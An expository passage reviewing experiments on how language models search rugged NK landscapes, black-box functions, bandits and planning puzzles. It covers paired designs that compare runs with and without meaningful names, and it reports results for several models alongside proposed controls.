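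Changing two settings at once doesn't help at 000 either, since 011, 101 and 110 also score less than 0.600. Only a searcher who changes all three settings at once gets to 111 directly. Whether a string is a peak therefore depends on the moves the searcher considers, and Vuculescu and colleagues argue that nobody can rate a landscape's difficulty without specifying the search method. They also warn against judging difficulty by K alone. One alternative is the correlation between a string's score and its distance from the best string. A landscape commonly counts as straightforward if this correlation is −0.15 or lower. In the example it is −0.43, but one-change search still fails from half of the starting strings.

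With K = 0, each choice has one setting that is better regardless of the other settings. The landscape has a single peak, and a searcher can find it in N + 1 trials by testing the starting string and then changing each setting once. With K = N − 1, any change replaces all N random numbers, so a string's score gives no information about its neighbours' scores. Each string has a 1 in N + 1 chance of scoring higher than all its neighbours, and a landscape with ten choices has about 93 peaks among its 1,024 strings. For values of K in between, one change replaces K + 1 of the N numbers. Over many landscapes from the generator, the correlation between the scores of neighbouring strings is $1 - (K+1)/N$, which for ten choices is 0.9 at K = 0, 0.4 at K = 5 and 0 at K = 9.

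### The alien game

In *Search on Rugged Landscapes* (2014), Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher had people search NK landscapes. In the game that came out of this work, participants imagine selling art to an alien species they have met. Each picture consists of ten symbols that the player switches on or off, and the player learns what the aliens like only by selling pictures. Albert and Billinger (2024), in *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, explain that the story and the cryptic symbols are meant to remove prior associations. Nobody has sold art to aliens, so players should start with no opinion about which symbols sell. But the story can't remove expectations about how such problems usually work, such as that similar pictures will fetch similar prices.

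In the 2014 experiment, success narrowed people's search to options close to what they already had, and failure gradually widened it. K had no direct effect on behaviour, but it changed how often people succeeded or failed. People also explored too much, because they gave up on small improvements too early.

Albert and Billinger reran a later version of the game with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. A player in this version has 24 trials to earn as much as possible in total, so at some point it is better to stop searching and keep selling the best picture. They replaced the symbols with the names of Greek letters and ran the model 69 times on each of three landscapes, with K = 0, 5 and 9, to match the 69 people in the human study. GPT-4o's behaviour over time looked quite similar to people's. Its steps became shorter after the start and longer again near the end, and about 20% of runs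 were still searching in the last trial, as with people.

GPT-4o took shorter steps than people, however. Each new picture differed from the best so far in an average of 1.31 settings for GPT-4o and 2.36 for people. The difference was clearest at the beginning, when people changed about four symbols and the model about two. GPT-4o's runs also varied less than people's. Adding 14 runs of the older GPT-3.5 raised the average to 2.20 and brought the spread close to the human one. Albert and Billinger present this as a possible remedy for low variance. But the GPT-3.5 runs must have taken much longer steps to raise the average that far, so the match comes from combining two unlike groups, neither of which necessarily searched as people do.

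Results were comparable when the task was to find the right nutrients for a newly discovered animal, or simply to choose 0s and 1s, so associations with aliens or art are unlikely to explain the short steps. However, all 69 runs for each K used one landscape, so differences between the three values of K could come from peculiarities of the three landscapes.

### What short steps reveal

GPT-4o may have taken short steps because it had a prior for smooth landscapes, where similar strings have similar scores. Alternatively, it may have been weak at search and made small edits because it failed to find a better strategy. Distinguishing these explanations first requires knowing when short steps are a mistake.

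Suppose that the best string so far scores two standard deviations above the average. If scores are roughly normal, and if we ignore the results of other trials, the correlations above give the chance that an untried string will beat it:

| Changes from the best string | K = 0 | K = 5 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 16% | 2% | 2% |

Short steps do at least as well as longer ones in every column. They also lose less when total earnings count, because a long jump from a good string usually lands on a mediocre one. The human average is therefore a poor standard, especially as people explored too much in the 2014 experiment, and GPT-4o's shorter steps may have been an improvement.

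Longer steps do better, however, when the best string so far is below average, and when it is exactly average, every distance has a 50% chance of an improvement. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas (2026), in *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, measured this on landscapes with 50 choices and K = 2, where a random string scores about 25. From scores of 20 to 25, changing 25 settings at once improved the score 87% of the time, compared with 51% for a single change. From scores of 30 to 32, a single change succeeded 17% of the time and five changes 7%. From 34 to 36, one change almost never worked and two changes worked 3% of the time, presumably because the search was by then at or near a local peak. A good searcher should therefore start with long steps if it starts low, shorten them as it climbs, and lengthen them again when it gets stuck, a pattern that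 an average over the whole game mostly hides.

Raising K to 9 would be a weaker test of a prior for smoothness than it might seem, because all distances are equally good there, and a model with perfectly accurate beliefs could keep making single changes without doing worse. Lowering K to 0, and stating this in the prompt, is a better test of skill. A competent searcher then knows the best setting of every choice after trying the starting string and ten single changes. A model that is still making single changes at trial 15 is searching badly, however smooth it expects landscapes to be.

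The experimenter could also start the model where short steps are the wrong choice. One such start is a very low-scoring string, with the prompt stating what a typical string scores. Another is a local peak, with the scores of all ten neighbours included in the history. If the model then submits one of those neighbours, no belief about payoffs can explain the choice, because the history already gives that neighbour's score.

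Two ideal observers, one starting from the true K and the other assuming K = 0, would also be a better baseline than people. On landscapes with K = 5, the difference between their earnings is the prior loss from wrongly expecting smoothness. The difference between the second observer's earnings and those of a model that also assumes K = 0 is the optimization remainder.

### Newer models on a noisy landscape

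The closest thing to a rerun on recent models appears to be *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026), which uses a simulated laboratory built around an NK landscape with four positions and K = 1. Each position takes one of 20 letters, which gives 160,000 candidates. Only the top 7% of candidates work at all, and the simulator rejects orders for the rest. The model gets 60 measurements over 15 rounds. About 15% of orders fail at random, and the other readings have noise with a standard deviation of about 7%. At the end the model nominates one candidate, and that candidate's true value is the model's score. Every campaign starts from a candidate worth 6.87, and the best possible is 8.76.

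Because readings are noisy, the model has to divide its budget between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Karim and Keon compared five models with simple scripted rules. Their "guessing rule" re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and spends the other measurements on that candidate's untried neighbours. A "model-guided rule" also estimates how much each letter adds to the score and uses the estimates to choose what to try.

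| Player | Measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 |

All five models did modestly worse than the guessing rule. The models achieved 40–47% of the possible improvement over the starting candidate, while the guessing rule achieved 53%. The guessing rule had an advantage because, after the runs, Karim and Keon set its number of re-tests to whatever had worked best. But it is a very simple rule, and a small neural network that they trained on other generated landscapes also beat all five models.

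The models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but measured too few. The best candidate they tested was about 1.0 below the best possible, compared with 0.67 for the guessing rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but often nominated a candidate that had merely had a lucky reading. In 78% of its campaigns, it based its final choice on one measurement, even though it sometimes reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens (word fragments) before a single round of orders.

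Karim and Keon tested whether a wrong belief about the landscape explained the lack of exploration. They took the three models that re-tested too much and told them how the landscape produces its scores and that working candidates tend to be neighbours. Neither this information nor a running summary of the readings changed the share of re-tests by more than five percentage points. When given a list of ten untried candidates, each one letter away from one of the model's three best, all three models re-tested much less and found better candidates, though they became somewhat worse at choosing among them. On a landscape made from real protein measurements, the same kind of list improved the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points.

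This looks more like weak search than a mistaken prior. The three models had the relevant facts about the landscape but couldn't turn them into candidates worth testing. When Karim and Keon removed the noise, the models also spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests, although a second identical reading should have shown that repeating was pointless. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about short steps, because it measured re-testing and not the distance between candidates. It also used only K = 1, where it is correct to expect neighbours to be similar.

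### Unknown functions

Black-box optimization poses the same problem with continuous inputs. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 50 trials on each of 296 problems. The prompt contained the allowed range of each input, the earlier proposals and their results, but not the function. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that samples points from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better points. Each entry below gives the model's wins first and CMA-ES's second.

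| Problems | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas, two inputs | 78–22 | 80–20 | 89–11 |
| 100 physical systems, two inputs | 37–63 | 42–58 | 40–60 |
| 48 standard test functions, two inputs | 23–25 | 28–20 | 26–22 |
| 48 standard test functions, five inputs | 11–37 | 12–36 | 16–32 |

The models won easily on the random formulas, lost on the physical systems, and roughly drew on the standard functions with two inputs but lost badly on those with five. Redko and colleagues attribute this to greedy search, in which the models go to the nearest promising region and stay there. This works well enough when a function has many low points but fails when the best point is isolated. Extra trials didn't help the models catch up. With five inputs, DeepSeek-V3.2's record against CMA-ES fell from 12 wins and 36 losses at 50 trials to 5 wins and 43 losses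 at 100.

The two sets of problems differ in a way that supports this explanation. In the first set, the task is to minimise the absolute value of a random formula. If the formula is positive in some parts of the square and negative in others, its absolute value is zero along a curve between them, so a search that keeps going downhill has a good chance of reaching a perfect score from almost anywhere. In the second set, the model has to recover two hidden parameters of a system such as a spring or a pendulum, and usually only one pair of values fits. The large win on random formulas is therefore weak evidence of general skill at search.

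Redko and colleagues also measured how much of the search space each player covered. They drew a circle centered on the average of the points tried, large enough to include the farthest one, and compared its area with that of the whole space. This measure is crude, since a single distant trial can enlarge the circle a lot. On the physical systems, the models covered 22% on average and CMA-ES covered 71%. On the random formulas, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 71%, more than CMA-ES's 45%, and this was also where it won most often.

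Redko and colleagues tested greed more directly by showing each model ten random points with their values and asking for five more proposals. All three models always placed the next proposal closer to the best of the ten points than to the most recent one. Instructing them to work like Bayesian optimization, which deliberately tests uncertain regions, didn't change this. In their written reasoning, the models described small adjustments around the best point as an approximation to following the gradient in the direction the function falls fastest.

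Redko and colleagues conclude that a model with no knowledge of the function falls back on its knowledge of optimization as a subject. In this sense the prior is a textbook method rather than an expectation about the function. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves open why the models used this method in particular, since textbooks also cover Bayesian optimization and one of the prompts included a request for it by name. One reason may be that Bayesian optimization requires a lot of calculation, whereas making a small change to the best point requires none.

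*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* (2026) offers some evidence for weak execution. It tested a model on a shifted ellipsoid, a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, where it is correct to expect nearby points to have similar values and to move downhill. The model did substantially worse than TPE, a standard optimizer, but better than random sampling. A hybrid of the model and TPE had the best average result. The paper attributes the model's performance to weak inductive biases, meaning the lack of a useful prior. But a model that expected a smooth bowl and acted on that competently should have done well, so poor execution seems at least as likely. There were only five runs, with large differences between them, so the result is weak evidence for either explanation.

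### Letting the model write code

If the difficulty is calculation, access to a computer should help. AgenticBBO-Bench, a benchmark Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, includes a comparison that tests this. It covers 77 tasks from five areas: standard test functions, machine-learning model settings, database settings, chip layout and molecule design. Every method starts from the same evaluated points and gets the same number of further evaluations. Computation between evaluations does not count toward this limit.

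The test functions are the most relevant part, because they have no meaningful names. The prompt presents them as an "anonymous optimization task" and omits the name of their source benchmark, which Redko and colleagues' prompt for standard functions had included. Chen and colleagues ran each player twice on each of 24 functions, and each function had 20 starting points and 100 further evaluations. The score runs from 0 for no improvement on the starting points to 1 for the known optimum, and 0.6 usually corresponds to the final result of a Bayesian optimizer on the same problem. The average quality over the whole run counts for 70% of the score and the final result for 30%, so finding a good point early matters a great deal.

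Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two versions. The direct version read the search history and wrote down the next point. The agentic version could also run Python in a workspace that lasted for the whole search. The direct version scored 0.460, close to CMA-ES at 0.484 and far above random search at 0.216. The agentic version scored 0.661, higher than every numerical optimizer tested, the best of which was TuRBO at 0.592.

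This changes how to read the results on greedy search. The weights were the same in both versions, so the model began with the same expectations about an unknown function. A poor score in the direct version therefore can't be due entirely to a bad prior. Redko and colleagues argue that a model with fixed weights can't change how it interprets feedback. A program that the model writes and refits after each result can make some of this adjustment instead. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the agentic version also worked in one continuous session and could look up the history in different ways.

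Ready-made optimization tools did not raise the agentic version's average score on eight tasks from four of the areas. It averaged 0.589 without them, 0.574 with suggestions from a Bayesian optimizer, and 0.538 with a fuller set of tools. The suggestions helped on both test functions in this group, so the lower averages came from the other tasks. When the full set was available, the model still used only its own Python code in about a third of the rounds.

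Another experiment replaced the model with TuRBO partway through the search. Over four tasks, this scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 for using the model throughout and 0.475 for using TuRBO throughout. Much of the model's contribution apparently came early, when a good prior should matter most. However, some of the tasks involved machine-learning settings with meaningful names, so the model's early contribution may partly reflect knowledge of those settings.

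The code a model writes can also reveal its assumptions. In one chip-layout task, the model fitted a linear formula to the layouts tested so far and used it to construct the next one. Its score rose from 0.551 after the first new evaluation to 0.664 after the fourth. A linear formula assumes that each change has the same effect whatever the starting layout, much as in an NK landscape with K = 0. An experimenter could collect such programs to check which kind of formula the model tries first and whether it drops that formula when the predictions fail. The programs can still mislead, because a model may choose a linear formula for convenience rather than as its best guess at the true function.

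The programs may also reflect very little of the model's prior. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas had Claude Sonnet 4 write a program that decides how many settings an optimizer should change at each step. They tested it on the NK landscape that had supplied its data and on 14 new ones, and it reached an average best score of 36.94, against 36.32 for the best alternative. But the prompt contained a table of measured success rates, and the program mostly looked up the answer there. The result shows that the model can turn data into a useful rule, but it shows almost nothing about what the model expected before seeing the data.

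### Groups of identical searchers

A prior that is harmless in one searcher can harm a group whose members all share it. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) tested groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b in July 2026. For 15 rounds, each copy searched the same hidden landscape, a 101 by 101 grid with payoffs up to 100. It could see the past choices and payoffs of three other copies, and its aim was to maximise its own total payoff.

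In the first round, 7,677 of 7,680 choices were the exact centre of the grid. The centre is a reasonable place for a single searcher to start, but when all 16 members of a group choose it, 15 of their first 16 trials are redundant. He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first prompt, telling each copy to choose its first cell at random, and the average payoff rose by 9.44 points. Changing who could see whose results, the main subject of the study, made a difference of less than 3 points.

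The model may start in the centre out of a habit of picking midpoints, or because it failed to consider what the other copies would do. He and colleagues favour the second explanation but say they can't exclude the first. The prompt could tell each copy that all the others will start in the centre. If a copy still started there, ignorance of the others' choices couldn't explain it. Running one copy alone wouldn't separate the two explanations, because both lead to a centre start.

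Even with random starts, the groups did worse than groups of Bayesian optimizers that received the same information. The optimizers found a payoff of at least 99 in 91–99% of games, compared with 62–76% for the groups with random starts and 25–54% for the default groups. Models in the default groups picked a cell close to a neighbour's previous choice in 77% of their later choices, compared with 54% for people in an earlier experiment on different landscapes. The correlation between copying and payoff was 0.87 to 0.90 for the Bayesian optimizers, 0.69 for people and 0.25 for the models in the default groups. These models copied often, but their copying apparently depended too little on how well the neighbour was doing.

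## The same problem with and without meaningful names

When a problem involves an unnamed function or an alien's taste in symbols, a model has only its general expectations about search to rely on. Most real decisions come with *semantic labels*, meaningful names for the options or variables, and a model that reads "buffer pool size" or "differentiation" can draw on what it has learned about databases or business. An experimenter can measure how much this knowledge matters by running a problem twice with the same payoffs and changing only the names or the surrounding story.

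On problem $i$, the gap between the two runs is

$$G_i = S_i^{\text{named}} - S_i^{\text{unnamed}}$$

where $S$ is a score for which higher is better. The experimenter then averages the gap over many generated problems. Both runs share the same payoffs, starting point and number of trials, so a problem that is simply hard tends to lower both scores and largely drops out of the difference.

If the gap is positive, the names carried information that was true of the problem, and the model used it. If it is negative, the names misled the model. A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The model may have no relevant information, or may have some and not use it. The names may help on half of the problems and hurt on the rest. Both scores may also be too close to the top or bottom of the scale for a difference to appear.

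In the three-armed bandit of Austin and colleagues, if the score is 1 minus the regret, Qwen3-32B's gap is +0.16 with the helpful names and −0.63 with the swapped, misleading ones. The model presumably had the same beliefs about the words in both cases. So the gap depends on how well the prior matches the problem, and a small gap doesn't imply a weak prior. The difference between the scores with helpful and misleading names is a better guide to the prior's strength. By that measure, Qwen3-32B relied on the names far more than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did.

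Where names are usually accurate, an ideal observer would use them and score higher with names than without, so the ideal gap between the two scores is positive rather than zero. The model's general expectations still affect the unnamed score, so it isn't a pure measure of skill.

### Tuning tasks with the names removed

Chen and colleagues compared the same problems with and without meaningful names in their benchmark of black-box optimization. They used six real tasks, two each from tuning machine-learning models, configuring databases and laying out chips. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with access to Python, attempted each task four times in each of three conditions. In the anonymous condition, the prompt asked the model to optimize "an unknown scalar objective" over inputs between 0 and 1, and the model scored 0.465 on average. When the prompt named the task and its variables, the average rose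 to 0.595. Adding expert notes lowered it to 0.569.

The first gap, 0.130, doesn't come from names alone, because the anonymous version also rescaled the inputs and hid their types and original ranges. In one of the benchmark's database tasks, for example, the named version includes the rule that a number below 0.5 switches a setting on and a higher number switches it off. With this rule, a model won't waste trials on values that must give the same result, but that advantage comes from the prompt rather than outside knowledge. A cleaner test would use the rescaled inputs and explain how they work in both versions, and add the names to only one.

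The second comparison is cleaner, because the two named conditions differed only in the notes. The notes helped on one database task and one chip task, and hurt on the other task of each kind. With four runs per task, the average drop of 0.026 could easily be noise. Some notes also contained textbook facts, such as that two settings of a standard classifier jointly control its flexibility. A current model very likely knows this once it sees the names, so the notes had little to add.

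Chen and colleagues then built three artificial problems to control what information the model had in advance. Each had twelve anonymous variables, only four of which affected the score, and allowed 48 evaluations after 16 starting points. Without hints, the model scored 0.685. When the prompt identified the four variables and correctly described the shape of the function (smooth, with a single best region and no interactions between variables), it scored 0.872. Either hint alone helped less. When the prompt kept the correct description but named four inactive variables as the important ones, the model scored 0.682.

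The wrong names lowered the score compared with giving the description of the shape alone. That description was still correct and had raised the score on its own, but with the false hint the score was 0.682, almost the same as the baseline of 0.685. The wrong names could have done far more harm. The prompt said that the other eight variables could stay fixed, and changing only inactive variables never changes the result, so a model that followed the hint completely would have made no progress on its starting points and scored about 0. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash must have stopped following the hint when its changes had no effect, at least in most runs.

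### Knowledge of a subject and remembered answers

Meaningful names can help a model either by bringing in general knowledge, such as how pigments mix, or by letting it recall published results for the same task. In *SemanticOpt*, Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5.4 with HEBO, a strong Bayesian optimizer that receives only numbers. The scores below are from 25 evaluations, where 0 is a typical random guess and 1 is the best possible result.

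| Task | Source of the data | GPT-5.4 | HEBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing neural networks (Nasbench201) | Public | 0.999 | 0.803 |
| Training settings for neural networks (PD1) | Public | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| Shape of an aircraft wing section | New | 0.581 | 0.738 |
| Settings for simulated robots | New | 0.883 | 0.933 |
| Mixing paints to match a colour | New | 0.961 | 0.871 |

GPT-5.4 beat HEBO on both public datasets and lost on two of the three new ones, which is consistent with it having memorised the public data. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. The paint task is the most useful for studying priors, because the data were new but the paints had names such as "Phthalo Green". GPT-5.4 could hardly have memorised the answer, so its lead there probably came from what it had learned about colours in training.

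Most of GPT-5.4's advantage came from its first few guesses. Meindl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4's five opening guesses to their own model, a Qwen 3.5 27B trained on the search histories of Bayesian optimizers. Starting from those guesses, their model beat GPT-5.4 on tasks where it had previously lost. An experimenter interested in the prior should therefore compute the gap on the opening guesses as well as on the final result.

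### Two worlds with the same facts

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) applied the paired design to factual knowledge. They sampled connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and gave every named person, place and organisation an invented name. A language model wrote articles from the renamed facts, and the researchers then put the real names back to produce a matching set. Each set has more than 6,000 articles. The names stay consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

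One task is to answer questions that combine several facts. A real-world question might ask who the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born is named after, and the answer is George Vancouver. The matching question in the invented world is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. Without any articles to read, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost 0 on the invented ones. In the other task, the model has to get from one article to another by clicking links. When the models saw only the links, GPT-5-mini and the Kimi-K2 models had success rates about 30 percentage points higher in the real world than in the invented one, and the other models about 20 points higher.

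Gu and colleagues then gave the models more information and measured how the gap changed.

| Added information | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One search for articles before answering | +4.0 | +1.3 |
| Searching and reasoning in alternation | −5.2 | −10.3 |
| Text of each article as well as its links | −9.3 | −7.0 |

A single search raised scores in both worlds, but more in the real one, so the gap widened. This was partly because the search tool used a language model to index the articles and found the relevant ones less often when the names were invented. The gap therefore measures the outside knowledge of the whole system, including its tools, and not only that of the models that answered the questions.

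The models' written reasoning in the link task gives more direct evidence that they used outside knowledge. One model, for example, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels. In the real world, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. These shares fell to 35% and 15% once the models could read the articles.

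Training can also close the gap, depending on the model. Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained small models to search for answers in program-generated fictional worlds of families and friends. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap on Gu and colleagues' questions was 8 points before training, 11 after training on real-world questions, and 0 after training in the fictional worlds. By Kabra and colleagues' scores, the gap for Llama-3.2-3B only fell from 4.8 to 3.8, and for Phi-4-mini it rose from 7.0 to 8.4.

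Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 17.7 to 34.6 with real names and from 9.9 to 34.2 with invented ones, so the gap closed because the model improved, not because it lost knowledge. The simplest explanation is that it got better at finding facts and had less need to remember them. The gap can therefore change because the model's skill changes, even if its prior stays the same, so both scores are worth reporting alongside the difference.

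Gu and colleagues removed only knowledge about particular people, places and organisations. They deliberately preserved general knowledge, such as the expectation that a university is in a city. The suspected bias in strategy advice also comes from general knowledge, so giving a company an invented name would not remove it. The prompt would still contain the word "differentiation", and the model would still have the same associations with that word.

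### Planning puzzles in disguise

Planning researchers have for years changed the names used in puzzles. In Blocksworld, the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The prompt formally defines each action's conditions and effects, so a solver can solve the puzzle without knowing that it is about blocks. Mystery Blocksworld, as *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes it, keeps these rules but replaces the names with words such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". These words have their own meanings, so a model may fail because it lost the helpful names or because the new ones misled it. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) distinguishes a "deceptive" version from one with non-specific names, which separates these two causes.

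In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld puzzles with meaningless tokens in steps. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% of the puzzles with the original names, 47.5% with half of the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. It never refused to answer. The additional failures were moves that broke the rules or were not written in a valid form. Invalidly written moves suggest trouble handling strange text, so part of the 27.5-point drop may be unrelated to knowledge of blocks. With only 40 puzzles, the size of the drop is also quite uncertain.

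More recent models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle and replaced all the names with random strings. Some of the tasks have up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools and one attempt per task.

| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings | Change |
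|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The early failures on renamed tasks were specific to early models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many renamed tasks as a prize-winning planning program, for which names make no difference. However, it produced substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks than on the originals, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The 14-task gap between its scores with and without meaningful names therefore understates how much the names helped. Experimenters should either report the amount of reasoning with the gap or tightly limit reasoning in both conditions.

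### Stories around games

An experimenter can keep a game's payoffs and change its story instead of renaming the options. In a well-known experiment, people made different choices when the same game was presented as a Wall Street venture than when it was presented as a community endeavour. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari tested whether language models respond more to the payoffs or to the story. GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 responded to both. These models are long out of date, so the study's design is now more interesting than its result.

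A story is harder to interpret than a name because it can change what a player should expect from other people. Suppose two players each choose between a joint project, which pays 4 if both join and nothing to someone who joins alone, and a solo project that always pays 3. Joining is the better choice if the other player is more than 75% likely to join. A story that describes the players as old friends might reasonably raise this probability from 60% to 90%, and a model that switched to the joint project would be acting on a prior about friends.

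The same switch means something different in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the game lasts one round and the prompt asks the model to maximise its own payoff, no belief about the other player can justify cooperating. A model that cooperates with a friend but not with a business rival has either changed its goal because of the story or failed to work through the payoffs. Using the same stories in both games would help separate the model's beliefs about people from the other effects of a story.

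### Ruling out other effects of renaming

The paired design assumes that replacing the names removes only knowledge, but it may also make the text harder to process. Gu and colleagues tested for this by giving the models all the articles needed to answer a question, mixed with some irrelevant ones. The models did as well or better with the invented names, perhaps because remembered facts no longer distracted them. So these names were not hard to process, and the gaps in the other conditions must have had another cause. It probably helped that the names looked natural. Random strings change the text more drastically, so results with one kind of name may not hold for the other.

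Another control is to check that the model understood the rules. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built fifteen professional tasks that depend on private rules, such as a company's overhead rate. They gave the model the same instructions with and without a short document stating the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its runs with the document and none without it. On one costing task, it passed all five runs with the correct document and none with a version in which three of the rules were plausible but wrong, so merely having an official-looking document did not help.

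Tian and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-Plus, which failed every run on two of the tasks despite having the document. They then put the rules and data into an ordinary conversation and asked the model to restate the rules and then solve the task. It did both correctly in all 20 conversations, so it evidently understood the rules, and its failures more likely came from finding files, using tools or formatting the output. In a renamed puzzle, the experimenter could similarly ask the model what each action requires and does, then have it apply one action to a given position. A model that passes both checks but fails the puzzle has understood the renamed rules, though it may still lose track of the strange names in a long plan.

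Invented names have associations too. A model may prefer an option called "Zorvex" to one called "Blint" for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Experimenters can control for this by using several random renamings and rotating the names among the options. Three names can be assigned to three options in six ways. Across all six, each option gets each name twice, so a preference for one name can't systematically favour the best option. If scores differ more between these six versions than between repeated runs of one version, the names are affecting the choices. Testing deliberately misleading names then shows how strong this effect can become.

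The last problem is that a model may recognise a puzzle even without meaningful names. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, but never identified the other four. Without meaningful names, it solved 97 tasks rather than 104 on the kinds it recognised, and 134 rather than 141 on the others. If recognition were the main reason for its strong results, it should have lost much more on the puzzles it didn't recognise. Recognition apparently made little difference, although the comparison isn't exact because the two groups contain different puzzles.

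Recognition could matter more in smaller problems with famous solutions, and the same worry applies to video games with masked names and graphics. An easy check is to ask the model afterwards what the problem resembles, but it may not report everything it recognised. Another check is to withhold the information needed to solve the problem. When Gu and colleagues withheld the articles, scores in the invented world fell almost to zero, so the models could not have recognised what the new names replaced well enough to help them much. The experimenter can also change a rule so that the famous solution no longer works.

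With these controls, the paired design could test the leaning in strategy advice. A generator would decide which of two plans earns more and produce past results for each. The experimenter would call the better plan "differentiation" in one version and "low cost" in another, and use several neutral pairs of names in the rest. The model's switching point, here the number of contrary results needed to change its choice, would then measure how much evidence the word "differentiation" counts for in its choice.

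## Bandits and random decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with only one state, so the player faces the same arms on every turn. Both are useful for studying priors because the player has to decide how much reward to give up for information, and the right amount depends on what the player expects to find.

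### Drawing and solving a random MDP

A common recipe for random MDPs is called Garnet. The experimenter sets the number of states, the number of actions and the number of branches, which is how many states each action can lead to. For every action in every state, the generator picks that many next states at random, splits the probability between them at random, and draws a reward. With three states, two actions and two branches, it might draw the first three columns of this table:

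| State and action | Reward | Next state | Long-run value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a | 0.6 | 1 (50%) or 2 (50%) | 7.33 | 0.29 |
| 1, b | 0.2 | 2 (20%) or 3 (80%) | 7.62 | 0 |
| 2, a | 0.1 | 1 (50%) or 3 (50%) | 7.34 | 0 |
| 2, b | 0.3 | 1 (70%) or 2 (30%) | 7.08 | 0.26 |
| 3, a | 1.0 | 1 (20%) or 3 (80%) | 8.47 | 0 |
| 3, b | 0.4 | 1 (60%) or 2 (40%) | 7.16 | 1.31 |

The last two columns come from *value iteration*. The experimenter starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

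$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $P$ is the probability of each next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, makes a reward count for 10% less with every step of delay. Each round of the calculation looks one move further ahead. In state 1, action a looks better one move ahead (0.60 against 0.20) and still slightly better two moves ahead (1.01 against 0.97). Three moves ahead, b wins by 1.66 to 1.42, because it usually leads to state 3, where the large reward is. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a tenth, and after 70 rounds every value in this example is within 0.01 of the exact answer.

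The loss is what a player gives up by taking that action once and playing perfectly afterwards. The discounted losses along a model's path add up, on average, to its regret, so the experimenter can see which decisions contributed most. If the prompt contains the first three columns, the task is pure planning, and picking action a in state 1 is a planning error whatever the model believes about the world. If the prompt leaves them out, the model has to learn the table by acting. Its regret then also includes the uncertainty loss from the three-part split, which even an ideal observer would incur. Computing that ideal observer is feasible for small bandits but soon becomes impractical for MDPs, because it has to track a belief about every transition and every reward.

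Experimenters who test language models often use mazes and grids instead, which are easier to describe in text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, generates grid worlds of five sizes and six wall densities, finds the shortest route with a standard search algorithm, and allows the model one and a half times that many steps. In a maze, a model can use ordinary expectations about space, such as that moving left and then right returns it to where it started. Those expectations don't help in a Garnet problem, where any state can follow any other.

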